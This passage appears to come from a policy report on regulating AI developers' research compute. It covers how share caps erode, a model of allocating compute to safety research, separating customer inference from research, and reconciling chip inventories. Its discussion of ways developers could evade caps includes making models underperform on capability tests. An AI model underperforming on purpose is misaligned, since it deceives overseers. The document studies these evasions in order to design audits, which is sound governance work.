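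A share cap loosens as the developer buys chips, and any cap loosens as software improves. After a cut from 50 to 5 percent, the developer regains its old amount of research compute once its fleet has grown tenfold. If the fleet doubles every six months, roughly the recent growth of Anthropic's compute spending, this takes about 20 months. If software also needs only a third as much compute each year for the same result, the developer can do as much as before the cut in about 11 months. In general,

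months = 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln(yearly fleet growth × yearly efficiency growth)

where both growth rates are multiples, such as 4 and 3.

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 to 10 a year, with the lowest for small pre-training runs and the highest for the whole process of building a model. They also cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. The table shows how many months of growth would offset a tenfold cut.

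| Yearly efficiency growth | Share cap, fleet grows 4 times a year | Share cap, fleet grows 3.3 times a year | Fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 23 | Never |
| 1.5 times (small pre-training runs) | 15 | 17 | 68 |
| 2.5 times (frontier pre-training) | 12 | 13 | 30 |
| 3 times (pre-training, earlier estimate) | 11 | 12 | 25 |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| 10 times (whole process, highest estimate) | 7 | 8 | 12 |

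The cut from a share cap lasts at most about a year and a half under every estimate of efficiency growth. The cut from a fixed-amount cap lasts longer, but how much longer depends almost entirely on which estimate is right.

The figures probably overstate the erosion for two reasons. First, the studies measure how much less compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. Those savings help a developer repeat last year's research with less compute, but they don't allow more experiments near the frontier, because frontier models benefit from the same improvements and move further ahead. Second, a cap would slow the discovery of new efficiencies. If efficiency triples yearly only at the old level of research compute, and the rate of improvement falls with the square root of the compute available, the 11 months become about 14. The delay would be shorter if the developer could copy methods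 from rivals outside the cap.

A regulator could offset the erosion by lowering the cap every year. If it expected efficiency to triple annually, it would divide the cap by three. But if efficiency actually grew by a factor of 1.5, the cap would become twice as strict each year, and if it grew by a factor of 10, the cap would loosen more than threefold. Lowering the cap automatically is therefore risky until developers disclose enough to narrow the range of estimates for efficiency growth.

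### Gan's model of research, safety and customers

In a November 2026 working paper, Gan asks where a regulator should find extra compute for safety research. He models an 18-month period, taken from an AI Futures Project example, that runs from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts. At full speed, half the compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The fleet doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive by the end because the models doing it improve. Gan assumes ε = 1/2.

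The regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, subject to two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. No stage of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the developer.

Compute for safety research can come from customers without slowing capability research. Taking it from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time before each new stage, but it delays both the better models that customers want and the end of the period, when capability research no longer needs its chips. If customers can use those chips then, finishing early is valuable, and the safety compute should come from customers' share. Otherwise, delay does little harm, and capability research should contribute too.

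The dividing line is the share of all compute that customers can use once the period is over. In the baseline it is 63.5 percent. If customers can absorb everything outside safety research, their share rises to 95 percent and they should pay. If they can use no more than their original 45 percent, capability research should help to pay. Changing the assumptions can reverse both answers:

| Assumption changed | Dividing line |
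|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| ε = 0.3 | 98.2% |
| ε = 1 | 41.1% |
| Capability research starts with 65 percent of compute | 97.4% |
| Customers may lose three times as much service | 106.5% |
| Customers' benefit from extra compute tails off faster | 239.9% |
| The period lasts 9 months at full speed | 60.6% |
| The period lasts 36 months at full speed | 60.9% |

Above 95 percent, capability research should contribute regardless of how much compute customers can use. This happens whenever ε is below 0.31 or research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute. If ε is above 0.85, customers should contribute even if they cannot use any of the freed chips. The evidence on ε does not rule out either case.

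The paper's risk figures are either assumptions or results calculated from them. Gan assumes AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and sets the productivity of safety research so that the model matches the group's figure of 40 percent under regulation. Moving customers' compute to safety early in the period then lowers the chance from 75 to 51 percent. With a starting chance of 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The dividing line is the same in both cases, so it does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. The model covers only one developer and assumes that the regulator can see how that developer uses its compute.

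Gan's equations can also compare a share cap with a fixed amount. With ε = 1/2 and a fleet that doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every 12 months. After a cut from 50 to 5 percent, the period ends after t months, where

2^(t/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) ÷ 0.316 = 6.78

so t is about 33 months instead of 18. If the regulator instead froze research at the initial amount of compute, capacity would not grow with the fleet, and the period would last about 100 months. Repeating the calculation for other values of ε gives:

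| ε | Pace just after the cut | Length with a 5 percent share | Length with a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 29 months | 50 months |
| 0.5 | 32% | 33 months | 100 months |
| 1 | 10% | 37 months | About 50 years |

Fleet growth makes the share cap's effect fairly predictable. The delay is between 11 and 19 months, even though the initial slowdown varies fivefold. A fixed amount could cause a delay of anywhere from a few years to half a century. Its one advantage is that it holds research back more and more as models improve, because the unrestricted fleet would have kept growing, whereas the constant share in AI Futures Project's floors causes most of its delay while models are still weak.

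That advantage may matter little to a country acting alone. If China would catch up within about a year, as AI Futures Project estimates, even the 15-month delay from a 5 percent share is too long, and a less strict share would work better. A fixed amount makes more sense in an international agreement meant to last many years, provided the parties can raise it if it proves too strict.

### Revising the number as models improve

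Nobody knows ε or how fast efficiency will grow, so any initial number will probably be wrong. AI Futures Project would revise its floors as models improve on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The regulator would need a rule for turning index points into compute. Cunningham and colleagues give a rough starting point. They estimate that since coding agents appeared, each additional ECI point has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 percent. To keep the pace of research constant with ε = 1/2, the regulator would have to multiply the cap by

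(1 ÷ 1.09)² = 0.84

for every point, a cut of 16 percent. After ten points the cap would be 18 percent of its original size. They also calculate that AI progress could accelerate without any growth in compute or staff if the productivity gain reached 15 percent a point. A regulator could use that figure as a trigger for moving from reporting to a binding cap. They call their calibration very rough, though, and the 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it should prompt a closer look before it changes a legal limit automatically.

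Developers would have reasons to distort the measurement. A developer could make its models underperform on tests, stop just short of the score at which the cap tightens, or delay finishing a model to run a large batch of research under the old limit first. Developers would gain less from this if the cap changed in small, frequent steps rather than a few large ones.

The effect of a cap also depends on whose score sets it. If each developer's cap depended on its own best model, the leader would face the tightest limit and have the strongest reason to hide its progress, while weaker rivals could catch up. If every cap depended on the best model in the industry, a developer that hid its progress would share the benefit with its competitors. But a small developer could then lose research compute because of a model it did not build and could not use.

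A cap would also make efficiency more valuable. A developer that could not give its agents more chips would have good reason to assign them to reduce the compute needed to run models, and each success would let the agents do more research under the same cap. The capability index might not reflect these gains, because a model that needs half as much compute to run can have the same score. The regulator would also need to track how much compute agents use for a standard set of research tasks, and to review the cap at least quarterly while research inference grows as fast as OpenAI reported.

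## Whether customer serving and research can be kept apart

Every cap in the previous section depends on the regulator knowing how much compute goes to research. This is hard to establish for inference, because the same chip can serve customers in the afternoon and run research agents at midnight, often with the same model still in memory. The two uses differ only in who requests the work and who receives the result.

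### One pool of chips

The invented developer with 100,000 chips serves customers for 18 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, or 25,000 chips on average. Suppose customers need 35,000 chips for twelve hours a day and 15,000 for the other twelve. The developer must have 35,000 ready for the busy hours, so 20,000 are free during the quiet ones. Those free chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours a month, exactly what its research agents use. The agents' work can wait for quiet hours, so the developer could run all of it on chips it bought for customers.

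An inspector who labelled each chip by its main use would find that the developer had 35,000 serving chips and no research inference, even though research agents used 10 percent of the fleet's hours. A budget therefore has to label hours, but the inspector cannot tell from the hardware what each hour was used for.

Anthropic runs its compute in much this way. Its S-1 describes "a single, fungible pool", in the passage Gan quotes, and "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that the company wrote its own software to distribute jobs among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Moving an hour of compute from customers to research probably takes little more than a change in that software. Because demand exceeds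 its supply, Anthropic may have few hours when customers leave compute unused. In that case, its managers decide which customers' requests to forgo for research.

SpaceX has divided computing sites between its own research and an outside customer. According to the company's S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data center. In May 2026 it agreed to rent capacity across Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Either company could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, after which SpaceX could use the chips for its own models.

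SpaceX sold those hours to an outside customer, but that customer may use them to train Claude. If chip rentals counted toward a minimum share for customers, two developers could meet their minimums by renting chips to each other. AI Futures Project would count only inference served to external customers, which excludes plain rentals. The developer that uses rented chips should also declare them, because the owner may not know what the chips are running.

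Chips are not perfectly interchangeable. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them. Gan gives the example of compute built for training once the training has ended. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that the company is moving from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and directly leased chips. For about 80 percent of the planned spending, Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. But these constraints mainly make it harder to switch between training and inference. Research agents and customers both need inference, so the same chips will usually suit both.

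### Data that comes back from customers

Serving a real customer can also advance the developer's research. AI Futures Project describes how an outside company could use the developer's model to generate training data, or to make the repeated attempts at a task that models learn from in reinforcement learning. The company could then filter and grade the results and send them back to the developer. The developer would record the hours as external inference because an outside company had requested them. If a tenth of the invented developer's customer hours were used this way, they would add 1.8 million hours to its research, a quarter more than it declared for its agents.

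The group would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data. Because the ban covers every model's output, two developers could not sell each other such data either. But the ban would be awkward for honest companies that buy material from data-labelling vendors, whose workers may use AI to write or check it. Developers would have to supervise those vendors more closely or give up some purchases. The ban also would not cover data that a partner gives away or exchanges for a discount. Lawmakers could ban acquiring AI-generated data by any means, but a literal reading of that rule would exclude much recent text from the web.

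A developer doesn't need a partner if it can train on its own records of how customers use its models. When a coding agent fixes a bug and the customer accepts the fix, the log contains a problem and a solution that the customer approved. AI Futures Project would therefore ban training on customer data and on anything else the developer keeps from external inference. The ban matters more if the law also pushes developers to serve more customers. If the group's suggested floors applied to hours in use, the invented developer's customer hours would rise from 18 million to about 45 million a month, and its logs would probably grow in proportion.

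A ban on training on customer logs would deprive honest developers of an easy way to correct mistakes that customers run into. Read literally, it would also prevent them from training a misuse detector on real examples of misuse. Lawmakers could exempt detectors, but auditors would then have to check how the developer used each exempt dataset. A ban without exemptions is easier to enforce, because training runs read their data from files and the developer can document where those files came from. But auditors would be much less likely to notice if an engineer read the logs and wrote similar exercises from scratch.

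### Who counts as a customer

Some people outside a company use its models to help develop those models. Contractors held 133 million chats with Anthropic's models on its human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An accountant who classified chats only by who was typing might record these as external inference, although they contributed to Anthropic's own work.

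An account's label can also be wrong without the company intending it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic investigated a tip from outside the company in April 2026. Anthropic found that some vendors' workers had exploited a security flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to the models. They used it for purposes outside their assigned work, and the access stayed open for several weeks.

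The law could count inference as internal if the user is the developer's contractor or a company under the same ownership as the developer. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that an AI company that supplies its own computing should not escape oversight by classifying its use as internal or failing to identify itself as a customer.

Contractors with several clients would have to keep a separate account for each. The rule would be harder on developers that belong to large technology groups. Google DeepMind's models, for instance, reach the public through other Google products, so treating every affiliate as internal would count ordinary product use as research. The rule would need to distinguish output that went to the public from output that went back into AI development, which could not be done from an ownership chart alone.

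Rival developers could also become each other's customers and run their research agents on each other's models. Each would then record the other's research as external inference, and neither would record any research of its own. To prevent this, a developer should have to declare the inference it buys for research as its own research inference. Honest firms could take the amounts from their invoices, so this would add little work.

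Employees are another source of error, because a researcher can sign in to the public product like anyone else. By the earlier estimate, the median OpenAI researcher's agents occupy between 8 and 51 chips. If 100 such researchers worked through customer accounts, 800 to 5,100 chips' worth of research would appear as external inference. The law could require staff to do all AI research through designated company accounts, and auditors could compare customer accounts with payroll and network records. Honest companies would have to monitor their employees more closely and separate researchers' use from that of lawyers and salespeople. Anthropic's financial accounts combine these uses under research and development.

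### Work done early or under another name

A developer that knows a cap is coming can generate training data before the cap takes effect. With ten days' notice, the hypothetical developer could run its whole fleet and put 24 million chip-hours into this, more than it usually uses for research inference in three months. AI Futures Project considers stockpiling one of the biggest weaknesses of even a complete pause.

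Lawmakers could limit stockpiling by giving very little notice of the cap, but honest companies would then have no time to rearrange their work. Lawmakers could instead require developers to list their stored datasets when the cap begins, and count the compute that produced a dataset against the budget when the developer trains on it. Companies might then have to reconstruct the history of old data without adequate records. Stockpiled data may become less useful as models improve, so some stockpiling could be acceptable if it allows an orderly start.

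If a cap exempts safety research, a developer has an incentive to label capability work as safety research. AI Futures Project would require developers to publish any work they label this way, which would make honest companies reveal some trade secrets.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the chance of catastrophe rises when a regulator must fix the division of compute before knowing how safety research works, compared with a fully informed regulator. In the ten cases where safety work does not advance capabilities, the increase is at most 0.28 percentage points. If safety work may have such spillovers, the increase can reach 5.9 points with the baseline limit on what customers give up, assuming that research chips can later serve customers. The increase is larger because spillovers reduce the delay that a given division causes, which leaves room for more safety research than the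 regulator had planned.

In that comparison, knowing in advance whether spillovers exist would eliminate the loss, while knowing whether safety research is productive would not reduce it. The figures depend on the risks Gan assumes. He also assumes that auditors see the true shares, so mislabelling could increase the loss. The figures still suggest that auditors should measure how much safety work contributes to capabilities, even when they have no reason to doubt the label.

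### Separate clusters

Lawmakers could require developers to run research and customer serving on different clusters. A cap on research inference would limit the number of chips in the research cluster, and inspectors could count them. But the invented developer's agents could no longer use the chips that customers leave free at night. The developer would need another 10,000 chips running around the clock, which would cost about $14 million a month at the $1.95 per chip-hour that Anthropic is estimated to have paid in 2024. It also could not lend research chips to customers when demand suddenly rose.

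Separating customer serving from research would increase the risk, described by Anthropic, of having the wrong infrastructure for its needs. It could also change where compute for safety should come from. In Gan's baseline, if customers could never use the chips freed from capability research, the best constant division would leave customers' share unchanged and cut capability research from 50 to about 41 percent of compute.

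Separate buildings alone would not keep research off the customer cluster, because a research agent could send it requests over the internet. Inspectors would have to control which accounts and networks could reach the cluster, so they would still have to decide who counted as a customer.

### Separate accounts and bills

A developer that rents chips could separate research from customer serving more cheaply by keeping a cloud account for each. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could use billing records and basic technical data to work out whether a job is training or inference and how much compute it uses. Cloud companies cannot currently verify finer details, such as what data a training run used, without access to the developer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope "confidential computing" services, which protect data while chips process it, will eventually let developers prove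 such details without revealing secrets. For now, a bill can show how many hours each account used, but not whether the developer ran each job under the right account.

Developers may not want cloud companies to see accounts labelled by purpose, because these would show how much each developer relies on research agents. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply and invest in Anthropic but also compete with it, according to its prospectus, which Reuters has seen. Cloud bills may also cover less of Anthropic's computing in future. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the property and power and operate the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News.

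Customers' payments could provide a better check. In the earlier example, the hypothetical developer declared 18 million hours as external inference, but 3.6 million of them, a fifth, were its own research. Auditors could compare the declared hours with the tokens on customers' invoices and the money the developer received. To make these records match, the developer would have to fabricate customers and revenue, which in a listed company would also mean deceiving investors.

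This comparison would be approximate because the compute needed per token varies. It also would not work for free users, who get no invoice. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of them, so a dishonest developer of that size could hide a lot of research in free use. Auditors would need to sample the accounts and the traffic, perhaps using the network taps that Cankaya proposes.

### Limits on the connections between chips

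Another approach is to restrict the interconnect, the network that links AI chips. Plan A would do this so that data centers could run models but not train them. When a developer trains a large model, many groups of chips each hold a copy of it and must repeatedly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the weights. During inference, the copies don't need to exchange data with each other.

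*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a study for MIRI's technical governance team, estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. In each exchange, every group sends about 1.3 terabytes and receives the same amount. With one exchange every ten seconds, the traffic averages about 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips doing inference needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second, even if every chip generates 10,000 tokens a second.

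They tested the idea on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Monitoring software recorded the traffic every 15 seconds while they ran different jobs:

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second on average |
| Low-communication training of one of them | Almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
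| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Generating short videos | Below 1 megabyte a second |

The low-communication test used DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for many steps before sharing its results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Spikes in traffic still triggered an alarm set at 1 megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit at that level would also prevent forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

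A patient developer might do better than this suggests. At 1 megabyte a second, the small DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours to send its 100 gigabytes. The ordinary run would have moved its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half, so the limit might slow the DiLoCo run about twentyfold without stopping it. The limit would be much more effective against frontier training, because sending one full set of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks. Better methods of distributed training could weaken that protection.

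One engineer could install the software in a few weeks, without new hardware. It measures only the amount of traffic, so it reveals little about customers or models. But it runs on the developer's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a dishonest developer could easily falsify the readings. Honest developers would need exceptions for loading a model onto the chips, which briefly exceeds the limit. The test used only four older chips and did not include research experiments. Reinforcement learning might stay under the limit because it consists largely of inference. LoRA, a training technique, might also stay under it because it trains only a small fraction of the weights.

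Even a perfect interconnect limit would not distinguish research inference from customer inference. It cannot distinguish inference on two different models, and research agents may use the same model as customers. An outside programmer fixing her company's training code may send almost the same text as an Anthropic agent fixing the code for the next Claude, so the network traffic looks alike even though only the agent's request is internal inference.

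The limit would not stop customers' data from coming back either, because a connection of 1 megabyte a second can carry 43 billion tokens a day at two bytes per token. But the limit would make large training jobs hard to run on chips declared for customers. Most mislabelled work on those chips would then have to be inference or experiments small enough to fit inside one group.

### How far auditors can hold the boundary

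Auditors can best enforce the boundary between customer serving and research when cheating would require changes to hardware or false records at another company. Their evidence is weaker when it depends on what someone intended or what happened to a model's output afterwards.

| Part of the boundary | What auditors can check | What they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No large training runs on customer chips | Network connections and traffic | That nobody has falsified the readings or added hidden connections |
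| Inference for paying customers | Invoices, payments and ownership | That customers do not return data or research results |
| Inference for free users | Samples of accounts and traffic | That the accounts belong to real outsiders |
| Research by staff | Company accounts, payroll and network records | That staff do not use private accounts at home |
| No training on logs or AI-generated purchases | The origin of files in training runs | That vendors are honest and staff do not imitate the logs |
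| No use of undeclared stockpiles | Datasets listed when the cap began | That the list was complete |
| Safety research | Whether the company published it | That the company did not do it mainly to improve capabilities |

Developers, their affiliates and their contractors could sign declarations covering the last column, with penalties for false statements. AI Futures Project would also rely on whistleblowers, who are more likely to expose an arrangement with an outside data company than an internal job put under the wrong heading. People at both companies would have to know about the arrangement, while a manager may be able to mislabel a job alone.

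The law could reduce this dependence on trust by counting inference as research unless the developer can trace it to an unrelated user. Suppose auditors could not trace a tenth of the invented developer's customer hours. Its research inference would rise from 7.2 to 9 million hours, or 12.5 percent of its fleet. It would then exceed a 10 percent cap even if every untraced hour had served a real customer. To avoid penalising honest developers, the regulator could phase in the rule while they improved their records, and accept sampling for free users.

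## Checking declared use against chip inventories

Customer records can help auditors decide whether an hour of inference served a customer or a research project, but only if the hour appears in the developer's books. Auditors can use compute accounting to look for missing hours by comparing the work the developer declares with the work its chips could have done.

### From a chip count to unexplained hours

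Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have each data center keep a register of what its chips did. Once inspectors had checked the register, the data center would have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a violation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues explain how to convert declared work into chip-hours. Together, the two reports describe a procedure with five steps:

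1. Inspectors find out how many AI chips the developer has and where they are, using sales records and counts on site. Cameras can then show whether any chips leave.
2. They multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period.
3. The developer declares what the chips did, including the models, data and code, preferably through equipment that lets inspectors test these without copying them.
4. Inspectors check the declared work, for instance by rerunning parts of it, and calculate how many chip-hours it needed.
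5. They subtract those hours from the total and examine what remains.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. Developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so a search might mean finding dozens of modest buildings, whereas only a few companies make the chips. According to *Article VI* of a draft treaty on AI, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

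Compute accounting is meant to detect undeclared jobs on declared chips, so inspectors would need other checks to find mislabelled jobs and hidden chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

They limit their analysis to violations that use thousands of chips for several months, which are hard to hide in a small unexplained remainder. A much smaller violation can exceed a research budget. If the invented developer declared 9.8 percent under a 10 percent cap, another 144,000 chip-hours a month would take it over the limit, a tenth of the hours it already cannot explain.

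### Work that chips do twice

Chips may do more arithmetic than the declared work requires. In training, a model makes predictions in a forward pass. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust the weights, using intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all those results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. The model FLOP count includes each operation once, while the hardware FLOP count also includes the repeats.

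Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ model FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra computation might consist entirely of repeated calculations, or it might include an undeclared run up to half as large. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass once would add about a third to the declared total. The developer would still have to explain the remaining 0.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

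Baker and colleagues suggest three remedies:

| Remedy | What inspectors do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only efficient work | Count active chip-hours, then subtract the hours an efficient version of the declared work would need | An honest but inefficient developer cannot explain all its hours |
| Limit repeats | Estimate the hardware FLOP and allow only a fixed ratio of hardware to model FLOP | A strict limit makes training less efficient |
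| Match physical patterns | Compare power use and data traffic over time with what the declared job should produce | A developer might squeeze the job into fewer hours and imitate its pattern |

Under the efficient-work remedy,

chip-hours credited = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

An H100 can perform about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations an hour. Suppose an honest developer declares 10²⁵ operations, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because some are repeated. At 50 percent utilisation, this takes 4.2 million chip-hours. An inspector who assumed the same utilisation would expect the declared operations to take only 2.8 million, leaving 1.4 million unexplained. Assuming 40 percent would reduce the unexplained time to 0.7 million chip-hours. But a developer that could reach 50 percent without repeating operations would then be allowed 0.7 million chip-hours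 more than it needed, and could use them for something else.

Baker and colleagues would base the assumption on the best results from similar jobs and clusters. Inspectors could also help less efficient developers reach that level, perhaps for a fee. A rival government might oppose this transfer of technology, but the possible gains are limited because training runs already commonly reach about 50 percent.

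Repeats matter less for research agents, because inference does not normally recalculate results in this way. Low utilisation is a harder problem, because inference often uses a tiny fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic. If an inspector assumed 3 percent utilisation when the true figure was 1.5 percent, half the chip-hours the agents used would go unexplained. A developer may also have a good reason to use its chips inefficiently, such as answering customers faster. For a budget on agents, recording which jobs occupied which chips, and for how long, is therefore safer than estimating chip time from the amount of arithmetic done.

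### Three sets of books

Up to three companies may already keep records of the same chips for their own business. The chipmaker knows how many it sold and to whom. The cloud company knows which customers rented which chips, for how long, and what they owed. The developer knows what it ran. If a developer left a thousand rented chips out of its declaration, the cloud company's bills would expose the omission unless that company falsified them too. If both companies left the chips out of their records, they would still need to get the chipmaker to alter its sales records or give a plausible account of where the chips went.

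This check is possible for two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rent most of their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's.

The check is weaker for developers that belong to large technology companies. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratories presumably use mostly their parent companies' chips. Google also designs its own TPUs, so one corporate group could control the chip design, the cloud records and the developer's declaration. An inspector would need figures from an outside supplier such as Broadcom, whose revenue Epoch uses to estimate the number of TPUs. Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, and no cloud company would bill it for chips it owned and ran itself.

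Cloud companies also rent from each other. Microsoft obtains some computing from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers, so the same chip can appear in two companies' records. An inspector who added up those records would count the chip twice and expect the developer to explain chip-hours that never existed. Serial numbers would prevent this if both companies recorded them.

Even accurate bills would not show how the developer used its hours. A tamper-proof recorder attached to each chip would reveal more. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor. This processor could confirm, for example, that a model's training stayed below a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. They think some version is technically feasible, but several security problems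 remain unsolved.

### The compute provisioning audit

Cloud records could be put to use much sooner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a "compute provisioning audit" that they think the United States could introduce in about a year. They designed it for a possible rule limiting how much computing foreign cloud companies could sell to certain customers. For each customer above a size threshold, the cloud company would calculate

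compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The compute provider would add up each customer's jobs and check the total against the chip-hours it had billed. Twice a year it would report each customer's total, with the supporting records, to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. If it could not measure utilisation, it could assume a standard figure or estimate one from power use.

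Billed hours would be more useful than FLOP for a research budget. By this formula, 10,000 H100s busy for 30 days would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent utilisation, but only 7.7 × 10²³ at the 1.5 percent that might be typical of generating text. A standard utilisation figure chosen for training would therefore overstate an inference customer's computing about 27-fold, while the billed time would be 7.2 million chip-hours in either case.

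A customer could split its work among several cloud companies so that none of them saw the total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. For a domestic budget, every cloud company could report to the same regulator, which would add up the figures. The regulator should collect these figures more than twice a year, given how fast OpenAI's research inference has been growing.

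The proposed cross-check would also be more convincing if someone other than the cloud company did it. The company would supply both the usage logs and the billing records, so it could make them match. An auditor could compare the bills with the customer's payments and the chipmaker's deliveries. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated company might evade it, but it would give a regulator a periodic figure that the developer did not produce.

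### Errors in the inventory

The records can differ even when everyone is honest, because some chips break. Few need replacing, though. In a study cited by Avellar and Grunewald, staff at a US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, the hypothetical developer would replace 450 of its 100,000 chips in a year, or fewer than 40 a month. If it wrote off 2,000 in a month, an inspector should ask to see them. Spare chips also belong in the inventory, because the developer could plug them in.

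Chips in transit can cause a much larger gap. Chipmakers usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach the data center, where installation can take weeks or months. If a developer's fleet doubles every six months and chips start work two months after their sale, about 21 of every 100 chips sold for that developer would not yet be in use. Inspectors therefore have to compare records by date, and someone has to track the chips between sale and installation. Response times can't be used to locate chips during this period, because that method works only once a chip is running and connected to a network.

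Resale is harder to follow. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The missing 50,000, more than a third of the total, may have gone to China, but nobody has proved this in court. Comparing import records with Nvidia's count revealed the gap but not what had happened to the chips.

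Someone can also fake the physical count. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators set up dummy servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers for inspectors to find, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check visitors' and staff's credentials, look for altered labels and make sure the equipment works. A built-in cryptographic key can also confirm a chip's identity, but only while the chip is switched on.

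They also suggest random return requests, in which the government would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If 2,000 of a fleet's 100,000 chips were missing, 150 requests would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Data centers already replace faulty chips, so the extra work would be small, and the government could lend replacements. For a domestic budget, an auditor could inspect the selected chips on site.

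### A balance with three ledgers

Suppose a cloud company has built a site solely for the invented developer. Inspectors can then compare the chipmaker's delivery records for the site directly with the cloud company's bills and the developer's declaration. All the chips are H100s, and the period is again 30 days. The chipmaker has delivered 108,000 chips, the cloud company billed the developer for 102,000, and the developer declared 100,000.

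| Entry | Chips | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered, according to the chipmaker | 108,000 | 77.76 |
| Still awaiting installation | −4,000 | −2.88 |
| Broken (100) and spare (400) | −500 | −0.36 |
| Moved to another site, with transfer papers | −1,000 | −0.72 |
| Expected in the cloud company's bills | 102,500 | 73.80 |
| Actually billed | 102,000 | 73.44 |
| Delivered but missing from the bills | 500 | 0.36 |
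| Declared by the developer | 100,000 | 72.00 |
| Billed but missing from the declaration | 2,000 | 1.44 |
| Declared uses and known losses | | 70.56 |
| Declared capacity that remains unexplained | | 1.44 |

The developer's own records would have shown only the last gap, of 1.44 million chip-hours. The total is 3.24 million chip-hours when the gaps found using the other ledgers are included, equivalent to 4,500 chips running all month.

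Inspectors then ask about the 2,000 chips that the cloud company billed but the developer did not declare. The cloud company's maintenance log shows that 500 were switched off all month. A subsidiary of the developer had rented the other 1,500 through its own account and used them for coding agents. Their 1.08 million chip-hours raise research inference from the declared 7.2 million to 8.28 million, or about 11 percent of the 73.8 million expected in the bills. The developer has broken a 10 percent cap, although its declaration put research inference at exactly 10 percent.

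Another 1.8 million hours are still unexplained, with 0.36 million from the chips missing from the bills and 1.44 million from declared capacity. If research agents used all of them, the true share would be almost 14 percent. Inspectors could look for the 500 missing chips by serial number, but to explain the 1.44 million hours they would need job logs or other evidence of what the declared chips were doing.

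Real balances would be messier because most large cloud companies serve many customers from the same sites. Inspectors would first have to reconcile the chipmaker's deliveries with each cloud company's whole fleet, and then divide that fleet among its customers.

### Undeclared compute

A chip inventory built from public records would be far from complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems worldwide, but estimated that they made up only 10 to 20 percent of existing AI supercomputing capacity. A regulator would therefore have to require owners and chipmakers to report.

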